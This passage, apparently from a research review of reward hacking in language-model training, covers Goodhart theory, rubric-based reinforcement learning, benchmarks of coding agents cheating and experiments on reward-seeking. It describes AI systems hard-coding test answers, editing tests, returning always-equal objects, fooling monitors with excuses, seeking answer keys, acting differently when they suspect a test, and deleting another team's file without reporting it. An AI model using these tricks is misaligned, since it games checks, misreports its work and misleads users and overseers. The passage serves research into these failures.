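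Most of these comparisons vary the size of the network, so they measure the effect of capability. Pan and colleagues also trained one Riverraid agent for longer with everything else fixed. Its proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

In other cases, more capable agents did not lower the true reward. In the game Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer. They also scored higher, because the plane earns points as it passes checkpoints.

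In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction to move in.

A walker wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east. On open ground, every step also takes the walker north. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 20 degrees south of east. The only way to get further north-east is to follow the fence, which leads slowly south. Similarly, a policy improves on both the proxy and the true reward until it reaches a limit on what it can do. After that, the changes that still increase the proxy may reduce the true reward.

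This leads to a rule for when to stop. If θ is the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, training should stop at the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert,$$

where η is the policy's position in the space and ‖*R*<sub>proxy</sub>‖ is the fastest rate at which the proxy score can rise. For the walker, θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is about 71 per cent of the fastest rate. Following the fence gains only 42 per cent of it, and the rule says to stop there.

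Karwowski and colleagues tested this on thousands of small artificial environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments, and the stopping rule prevented the fall every time. But the rule also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might start to fall.

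The rule would be hard to apply to RLVR. It requires an estimate of how often the model produces each possible response, and there are far too many possible responses to estimate this for each one. It also needs a limit on the angle, and if the limit is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. A developer could try to estimate the angle by having experts check some of the accepted responses.

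### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to familiar behaviour, where the proxy is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under, say, a normal distribution.

Suppose that the probability of the proxy overrating a response by more than *t* points is 1/*t*². A response overrated by more than 1,000 points then has a probability of one in a million. If the policy instead produces such responses 1 per cent of the time, its average score rises by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If it produces responses overrated by more than a million points once in 100,000 times, its average score still rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence falls to about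 0.00015.

The policy can therefore have a very high average score while hardly differing from the original model and being no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think it is more likely that the score and the distance from the original model would both keep growing, in which case usefulness might grow too.

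If the proxy's errors are *light-tailed* and independent of a response's true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it.

They tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one model overrated. Using the best of these in 1 per cent of responses would have increased the KL divergence by more than 13 and the average score by less than 0.03.

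RLVR can't have the catastrophic version of the problem because its pass-or-fail reward is bounded. Even the best hack earns 1, the same as a correct answer, so a rare hack can't dominate the average by being hugely overrated, though it can still become common. The reassuring theorem does not apply to RLVR either, because it assumes that both the score and the true quality can grow without limit.

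### A proxy that was good at the start

Nearly every proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, so a more practical test is whether training lowers the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's.

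By this standard, the policy in the table above isn't reward hacking until *d* passes 5, even though it is over-optimised from 2.5 onwards. The small Qwen model that learned to copy hints meets the standard because it ended up giving far fewer correct answers than before.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy, true reward improves whenever the penalised score does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of the penalty as σ√(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation and σ the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The penalty falls only from 0.87σ at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6σ at 0.8, so the proxy has to be very good before the policy can safely move far from the base policy.

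They measure the departure by the χ² divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when initially rare behaviour becomes common. If a response's probability rises from one in 10,000 to one half, the KL divergence is about 4 and the χ² divergence about 2,500. In tests on traffic, pandemic control, blood glucose and RLHF, their method produced a higher true reward than the usual KL penalty.

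In RLVR, a high correlation between passing and being correct at the start of training may not prevent hacking later. Suppose 30 per cent of the model's answers are correct and 1 per cent are hacks that pass. The correlation is then about 0.98. These are the same starting probabilities as in the earlier example with 100 prompts, in which a hack that worked on every prompt came to dominate. A χ² penalty would discourage this, but it would equally discourage the model from learning to solve problems it could rarely solve before.

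### Training against a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested longer optimisation with recent methods. A rubric lists criteria for answering a particular question. A language model, the verifier, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics extend RLVR to questions whose answers a program can't check.

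The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses against the same rubrics the verifiers used, but the panel's grades were not used in training.

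With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects. The panel's score rose much less, levelled off and then started to fall. With the strong verifier, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit but all three panel members rejected. They also asked some or all of the panel to compare the final model with the original on a seven-point scale, without showing them the rubric.

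| | Medical, weak verifier | Medical, strong verifier | Science, weak verifier | Science, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

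The 65 per cent covers only newly credited criteria, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of all the model's credit was undeserved. It could also rise partly because the model had fewer real improvements left to make. The panel's own score is therefore better evidence that the later training with the weak verifier wasn't helping.

Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support this. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

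The stronger verifier wrongly credited about a seventh as many criteria as the weak one, but made the same kinds of mistake. Both accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the response only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the one required. Larger Qwen models given the same medical training with the weak verifier showed much the same rise in wrongly credited criteria.

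#### What a better verifier could not fix

Even the model trained with the strong verifier did worse than the original model when its answers were judged without the rubric. On the medical questions, panel members preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8 per cent of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer for 78.4 per cent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

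The rubrics themselves are a plausible cause. About 90 per cent of their weight was for including something in the response, and less than 9 per cent was for making correct claims or leaving out unwanted content. During training, the model met more of the first kind of criteria and slightly fewer of the second. Its answers got longer and contained more false claims. A verifier that applied the rubrics perfectly would still have rewarded much of this.

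These findings are limited because each configuration had only one training run, and the judges were language models that may share biases, for instance about how long an answer should be. The rubrics' emphasis is also only correlated with the drop in quality. The gain on HealthBench doesn't resolve these uncertainties, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics that mostly reward what an answer includes.

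Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training without an outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. This likelihood should rise as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the runs with the weak verifier, the training reward didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end.

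### When more optimisation is harmless

Best-of-*n* selection can't reduce the number of correct answers if the verifier only passes or fails them and accepts every correct one. As before, let *p* be the probability that a response passes and *q* the hacked share. If we draw *n* responses and pick any that passes, the probability of ending up with a correct one is

$$(1-q)\,\big(1-(1-p)^n\big),$$

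which only goes up as *n* increases. The verifier treats all passing responses alike, so drawing more of them doesn't favour the hacks. If 20 per cent of responses pass and a tenth of those are hacks, going from one response to 16 raises the chance of a correct answer from 18 to about 87 per cent.

The chance of a hack also rises, from 2 to nearly 10 per cent. This trade-off may be worthwhile if a hack is no worse than an ordinary failure, as with a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but it may not be if the hack deletes a test or breaks into another company's systems.

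The same reasoning applies to the RLVR objective with a KL penalty, if training could reach the exact optimum for each prompt. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so the hacked share *q* stays constant and correct answers become more common as the penalty weakens. In real training, responses share parameters, so the hacked share can grow enough to reduce correctness, as Moya and his co-authors prove. The small coding models trained with weak tests showed no such growth.

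Developers can also update the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues calculate the expected effect of collecting new feedback and training a new reward model at regular intervals. If *k* rounds cover the same total distance *d* as a single round, and *a* and *b* stay the same in each round, the final true reward is higher by *b d* log *k*. Fresh feedback helps because each new reward model learns from responses the policy has recently started to produce.

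Repairing a test suite during training might have a similar benefit, and it is often easier than collecting human preferences, since one new test can remove a whole class of errors that the suite had been accepting. Qwen's team did something similar when they blocked their coding agent's route to published fixes. However, the formula doesn't cover such repairs. A new round of human feedback can reveal a problem nobody was looking for, whereas an engineer has to discover an exploit before writing a test against it.

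## Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that stronger models generally cheated more on programming tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant trend over time, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found more reward hacking, by its measure, in weaker models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found that larger models learned to hack far more often than smaller ones given the same flawed training.

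| Study | Models | Tasks | What counts as cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Eight, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen | 103 contest problems and 349 software bugs, altered so that no honest solution passes | Passing the tests | Stronger models generally cheat more |
| Gabor and colleagues | Ten in a common setup, and three commercial coding agents | 154 hard contest problems, nearly all solvable | Writing test answers into the code, or tampering with the tests | No significant trend over time |
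| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and six others | 30 large programs, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel | Scoring higher on visible tests than on hidden ones | Stronger models have a smaller gap |
| Beigi and colleagues | Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters | Contest problems with exploitable tests | Passing the flawed tests while failing the complete ones | Hack rates of 8, 48 and 65 per cent |

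One reason for the disagreement is that a model's rate of cheating depends on how often honest work fails, as well as on its ability and inclination to cheat. Suppose a model cheats only when it can't do a task honestly. Then

$$P(\text{cheated pass}) = P(\text{honest work fails}) \times P(\text{tries to cheat}) \times P(\text{cheat works}),$$

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. A more capable model fails less often, so it has less to gain from cheating, but its cheats are more likely to work. The middle term is its inclination to cheat, which could go either way.

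Suppose a weak and a strong model both try to cheat on 20 per cent of the tasks they can't solve, and that cheating works 25 per cent of the time for the weak model and 90 per cent for the strong one. If the weak model can't solve 40 per cent of a set of fairly easy tasks and the strong model can't solve 2 per cent, the weak model passes 2 per cent of the tasks by cheating and the strong model about 0.4 per cent. If none of the tasks has an honest solution, the figures are 5 and 18 per cent. The strong model has fewer cheated passes on the easy tasks and more on the impossible ones, even though both models are equally inclined to cheat.

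### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong and colleagues made tasks impossible by changing the tests to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, one test expected a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests required different answers to the same question. The researchers told the models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to write code to fit it, so any pass broke the instructions.

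On the software bugs, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 each passed about half of the conflicting tasks. GPT-4.1 passed so rarely that the researchers had only 13 passes to classify. But the trend doesn't hold for every developer. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

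The pass rate counts only successful cheats, so a model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that stops and reports the problem. Some of the upward trend may therefore come from models getting better at cheating, rather than trying it more often. Thaman similarly says that ImpossibleBench measures the capability to fabricate a solution, while his own benchmark measures the propensity to exploit when honest solutions exist.

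This reading fits well with a result from Zhong and colleagues, who expected more cheating on harder tasks but found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy. They suggest that a model may have to understand a large body of code before it can cheat.

A single cheating rate is a poor measure of a model's inclination to cheat, because the rate can change sharply with the prompt. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the prompt only told them to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. With the strict instructions, o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time, but GPT-5, the stronger model, cheated only 1 per cent of the time. On the software bugs, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent, so their effect also depends on the task.

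Gabor and colleagues found nine problems in their collection that were unintentionally nearly impossible, because the tests either accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, wrote the expected answers into its code on four of the nine, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three. In ImpossibleBench, with similar tools, GPT-5 cheated on about 0 per cent of contest problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5 per cent.

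Gabor and colleagues suspect that a model is more willing to copy an answer that is correct but different from its own than one that is plainly wrong. The strict instructions in ImpossibleBench could be another reason. Gabor and colleagues also point out that many cheats in ImpossibleBench consist of correcting a wrong test, which a user might welcome if the instructions had not forbidden it.

### Tasks that a strong model can solve

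Outright cheating was rare on the other 145 problems in EvilGenie. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote test answers into its code on three of them, and GPT-5 did so on one. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems cheated less, and the researchers found no cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They warn that the benchmark stayed the same while the models improved, so the better models may still cheat on harder tasks. Thaman's results make this plausible, since all 13 models he tested cheated more on the harder variants.

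A rough way to check whether difficulty explains the difference is to divide each model's cheats by the number of problems it failed to solve legitimately. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to solve 84 problems legitimately and cheated on three of them, or 3.6 per cent. GPT-5 failed to solve 33 and cheated on one, or 3 per cent. The gap between their raw rates (2.1 and 0.7 per cent) almost disappears, as it would if difficulty were the whole explanation, but this comparison is based on only four cheats.

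The answer also depends on what counts as cheating. Gabor and colleagues separately counted *heuristic solutions*, which use a method that works for many of the tests but not in general, such as always returning zero for large inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted 30 of these and GPT-5 submitted one. If they count as cheating, Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 39 per cent of the problems it didn't solve and GPT-5 on 6 per cent, and difficulty no longer explains the difference.

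SpecBench has a much bigger problem of this kind. Its visible tests check one feature at a time, while its hidden tests combine those features in ways the specification requires. For example, a database might have to sort, group and join tables in a single query. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between scores on the visible and hidden tests the reward hacking gap. They found that the gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

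All the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so the gap nearly equals the share of hidden tests a model fails. Saying that stronger models have a smaller gap is therefore almost the same as saying that they write better software. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often the features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had created. An honest programmer of limited ability would leave the same gap, and Zhao and colleagues agree that such failures are not deliberate reward hacking.

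SpecBench is therefore weak evidence that capability makes models less inclined to cheat, but better evidence about how far a user can trust passing tests. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. If developers give stronger models larger programs to write, the added size would tend to widen the gap while the added capability would tend to narrow it.

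### When a shortcut pays anyway

The formula above assumes that a model cheats only when honest work fails, but a model may also cheat because a shortcut is quicker or more reliable. In Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8, 63 per cent of the successes relied on a known fix. Many of these were probably such cases, since a model this capable might well have fixed some of the bugs itself.

The audit covered only one model, so it can't show whether a weaker model would have cheated less. The 63 per cent is also a share of successful runs, so it's hard to compare with rates based on all runs. If a model passed half its runs and retrieved a known fix in 63 per cent of those passes, it passed with a retrieved fix in about 32 per cent of all runs.

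*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports pass rates with and without cheating for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average but solved only 26.1 per cent of the tasks without cheating, so 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated, usually by searching for published solutions or reading the answer from the evaluation's files. Cheating raised some models' pass rates to as much as five times their honest solve rates, so measuring capability by pass rate on the same test could badly distort any comparison of cheating with capability.

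The clearest example of a rewarded cheat comes from SpecBench. The task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it used an existing compiler to work out the right output for each visible test and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent kept the version with the higher visible score and discarded the real compiler.

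### Better ways to cheat

A model that cheats less often can still be better at cheating. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheats in ImpossibleBench into four methods: editing the tests, writing special cases for them, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and keeping a record of earlier calls so that the same call returns different results. When one test required two items to be unequal and then equal, o3 wrote code that changed how the items compared after the first check.

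On the conflicting software tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 per cent of their cheats. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder used the obvious method, editing the tests, in more than 79 per cent of theirs. Yet Claude Opus 4.1 cheated about as often as o3, so neither how often a model cheats nor its general ability predicts its method very well.

The method matters because a defence may stop only some of them. Making the tests read-only prevents a model from editing them but does nothing about an object that equals everything. Detection is also harder in complicated code. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to look for cheating, the monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheats on contest problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the software bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 fooled one monitor by explaining that its change preserved "backward compatibility", although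 the change contradicted the task. (Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood.)

#### Learning to hack at different sizes

Beigi and colleagues avoided some problems with comparing released models by training Qwen models of three sizes in the same way. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete suite with three known weaknesses. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests could fail, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests ran. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of these tests and less than 10 per cent of a complete suite.

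By the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked 8 per cent of the time, the 7-billion model 48 per cent and the 14-billion model 65 per cent. The 14-billion model's score on the complete tests rose to 49 per cent around step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent, while its score on the flawed tests rose to 86 per cent.

Beigi and colleagues think that hacking requires what they call *proxy reward internalization*, the ability to judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether a flawed test would accept it, and explain how it gets past the test. They asked each model to do all three for a fixed set of hacks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave clear answers to all three for only 10 per cent of the hacks, compared with 62 and 78 per cent for the larger models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the three abilities appeared at about steps 27, 47 and 103, before sustained hacking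 began at about step 164.

They describe this as a threshold-like pattern, but three sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steady rise. The 7-billion score also seems to come from a base model and the 14-billion score from an instruction-tuned one, and instruction tuning raised the internalization score at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Other experiments don't show a simple effect of size either. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack from the reward alone, but the larger Qwen2.5-7B did not. A very small model may be unable to discover or carry out some hacks, but once a model is large enough to do so, its size doesn't determine whether it will.

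As in EleutherAI's experiment, a model could understand an exploit without using it much. An instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest internalization score in these comparisons, 82 per cent, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. Beigi and colleagues also switched a copy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to the complete tests after it had learned to hack. Its hack rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but its internalization score stayed at about 73 per cent. When they brought back the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

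### How much depends on the developer

Among the five models AISI tested, the stronger ones were no more likely to cheat. Help Net Security reports that AISI attributes the differences in cheating more to training and alignment than to capability. Two newer comparisons cover more developers.

CheatBench has tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, programming, research and professional work. Each task contains bait, such as a file with a ready-made answer. The instructions don't forbid using the bait, so a model has to infer that using it defeats the purpose of the task. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) describes how one of Anthropic's Opus models failed seven times to design a protein and then found another agent's designs. The model wrote that it shouldn't look at them or copy them, and opened the file in its next action.

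In September 2026, according to Infobae, cheating rates on CheatBench ranged from 48.2 per cent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.6. In the later edition reported by IT Brew, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11 per cent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 39, Gemini and DeepSeek scored 75, and Grok scored 78.

The two editions don't appear to be comparable. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* lists Muse Spark 1.3 among the models in the September test, where the lowest rate was 48.2 per cent. The same model's rate was 39 per cent in the later edition, so the tasks, setup or scoring must have changed, or the results must vary a lot at random. The September results also depended heavily on the kind of task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 per cent of the game tasks and 100 per cent of the knowledge-work tasks, a much wider gap than the one between the best and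 worst models overall.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, shows larger differences between developers.

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This definition of cheating is broader than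 the one in the coding studies, and it has little to do with whether the task was too hard.

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* says that three more OpenAI models came directly after GPT-6.2 Astra. *Open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, did badly, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. (Gray Swan built 12 other safety tests with Nvidia, but says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.)

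This clustering suggests that a developer's training choices matter a great deal. Differences within the top group mean much less because, if the scenarios count equally, a model that always cheated in one of the 25 and never in the others would score 4 per cent, about the same as the two Claude models. Flash is Google's smaller and faster line, so its score of 62.8 per cent may be a poor guide to Google's strongest models.

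Some of the apparent difference between developers' models could come from the software the models run in. 24tv.ua reports that in CheatBench, Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and Muse Spark in Meta's own coding tool. Gabor and colleagues could check this for two models. GPT-5 cheated at similar rates in Codex and in their common setup. Claude Sonnet 4 cheated more in the common setup on the nine ambiguous problems, but about equally in both setups on the rest.

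The best evidence that training matters comes from comparing models from the same company. On both ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie, which used different tasks and definitions of cheating, Anthropic's newer and more capable models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Something must have offset any tendency for greater capability to increase cheating. On EvilGenie, the reason could be that the newer models solved more tasks honestly. That can't explain the ImpossibleBench result, because its tasks can't be solved without cheating.

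### Models that recognise the test

A third possibility is that newer models cheat less on these benchmarks because they recognise that they are being tested. In peralice's experiment, telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark made it cheat much less, but telling the previous version the same thing had little effect. If that result generalises, cheating could fall from one version to the next partly because the newer model is better at recognising tests. CheatBench and the Frontier Hazard Tracker seem vulnerable to this, since a convenient file of answers might look like a trap.

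But recognition can't explain the whole pattern. ImpossibleBench is highly artificial, with tests that openly contradict each other, yet GPT-5 still cheated on most of its software tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, also a recent and strong model, cheated so much that METR couldn't get a robust measurement.

Recognising a test can also lead to more cheating, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the answer key to BrowseComp. The effect probably depends on what the model has learned to do in tests, such as behave well when observed or get the highest score available.

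To measure the effect, a tester could give several generations of models the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and compare how much each generation's cheating rate changes. peralice did this for two closely related models in one environment. Repeating the comparison on ordinary work would be more informative, with models that have no particular reason to suspect a trap and a tester who knows which tasks they could have completed honestly.

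## Does this training make a model pursue the grader's approval?

Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to do what it believes its grader rewards, even when the model believes users or developers want something else. The best evidence comes from a single OpenAI training run, and it doesn't show whether the model sought approval for its own sake.

A model that cheats on weak tests might do so for several reasons. It may have a narrow habit, such as writing the expected answers into its code. It may have a strong drive to finish tasks and treat rules as obstacles. Or it may be reward-seeking and cheat because it expects a high score. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, all three can lead to the same code, and training reinforces that code regardless of which one produced it.

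A model that cheats to earn reward would stop if it came to believe that the grader gives full marks for admitting failure, but a model that cheats because it is driven to finish the task would not. The model driven to finish would also behave the same way on work that nobody grades, while the reward-seeking model's behaviour might depend on whether it still imagined a grader.

### Why theorists disagreed

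In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this kind of training need not produce a model that aims at reward. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins when it acts, so the resulting training update strengthens that processing. The update would strengthen processing about the button only if it were already guiding the robot's actions.

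Turner also rejected the argument that selecting for high reward must produce something that wants reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as getting rubbish into bins. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans mostly want other things.

Other researchers thought that training might well favour models that reason about reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions two earlier versions of this idea. Ajeya Cotra distinguished "sycophants", which want a high score, from "schemers", which want one only because scoring well helps them gain power later. Joe Carlsmith similarly distinguished models that value reward for its own sake from those that value it as a means to something else.

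The argument for expecting such models is that a single goal can apply to every task. Training can reinforce special-casing tests only on tasks that have tests, but it can reinforce "work out what the grader wants" on almost any task. Similarly, in the toy example with 100 prompts, a hack that worked on all of them overtook more common skills that each worked on only one. Schemers may be at a disadvantage here because they need an extra step of reasoning from their long-term goal to the score. Redwood Research suggests that this step might weaken if training never uses it.

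Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed the argument into the behavioral selection model, which they use to work out which patterns of thought lead to actions that cause training to keep those same patterns. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives three main answers: seeking reward or something close to it, scheming, and a "kludge" of many separate habits working in combination. All three can produce the best-scoring behaviour in training, so the score can't determine which one a model ends up with.

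The two sides therefore agree on more than the title of Turner's essay suggests, since neither thinks that selection for reward proves that a model seeks it. Whether a model seeks reward depends heavily on what it already thinks about when reinforcement learning begins. Turner had assumed that agents would know nothing about reward early in training. He now accepts that training could reinforce thoughts about rewards and graders, because language models have already read about them, but he still doubts that ordinary training will produce a model whose main aim is the reward signal.

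Some critics think even his narrower claim is wrong. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that could settle the matter.

### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

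The simplest way to do this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe it or may suspect a test. When the researchers tried it, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would want. Another model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model can therefore look loyal to users on such a test.

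They instead used *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), training a model on invented documents that treat a claim as true so that it acts as if it believed the claim. The documents included news articles, company memos and academic papers. Some described an OpenAI grader that scores code higher when it uses list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, rather than explicit loops. The documents did not show models acting on this preference, because the model could then have just copied them.

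Instilling one belief isn't enough, because a model might start using comprehensions on the assumption that users like them too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership did something similar. After training on documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and used comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against a rival and trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader *G* prefers a feature *f* and the rival *D* prefers the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. If *R* is the share of responses that contain *f*, the grader gap is

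$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A model that uses comprehensions 70 per cent of the time, whatever it believes, has a gap of zero. One that always follows the grader has a gap of +100 percentage points, and one that always follows the rival has a gap of −100.

A rate that starts near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move closer to that limit, so even a large effect can produce only a small gap. A rise from 90 to 99 per cent is only 9 points, but it increases the odds from 9:1 to 99:1. The researchers therefore converted each rate *R* to its log odds, log(*R*/(1 − *R*)), before subtracting when they calculated their averages.

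They measured three choices of coding style with no right answer: using comprehensions or loops, using single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The rivals were the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to follow it when writing code. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents.

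### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of style, pair of authorities and direction, then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed much less. If the later checkpoints had only become better at learning from documents, those gaps should probably have grown too. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some other tasks, including agentic programming exercises.

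The later checkpoints might instead remember facts about graders more readily than facts about anyone else. In one transcript, the last checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks, didn't recall that the leadership liked double ones, and used single ones. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, including better learning from the documents and longer reasoning, and found none that adequately explained the increase. Thinking of the grader first may also be part of reward-seeking.

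#### Two tests of honesty

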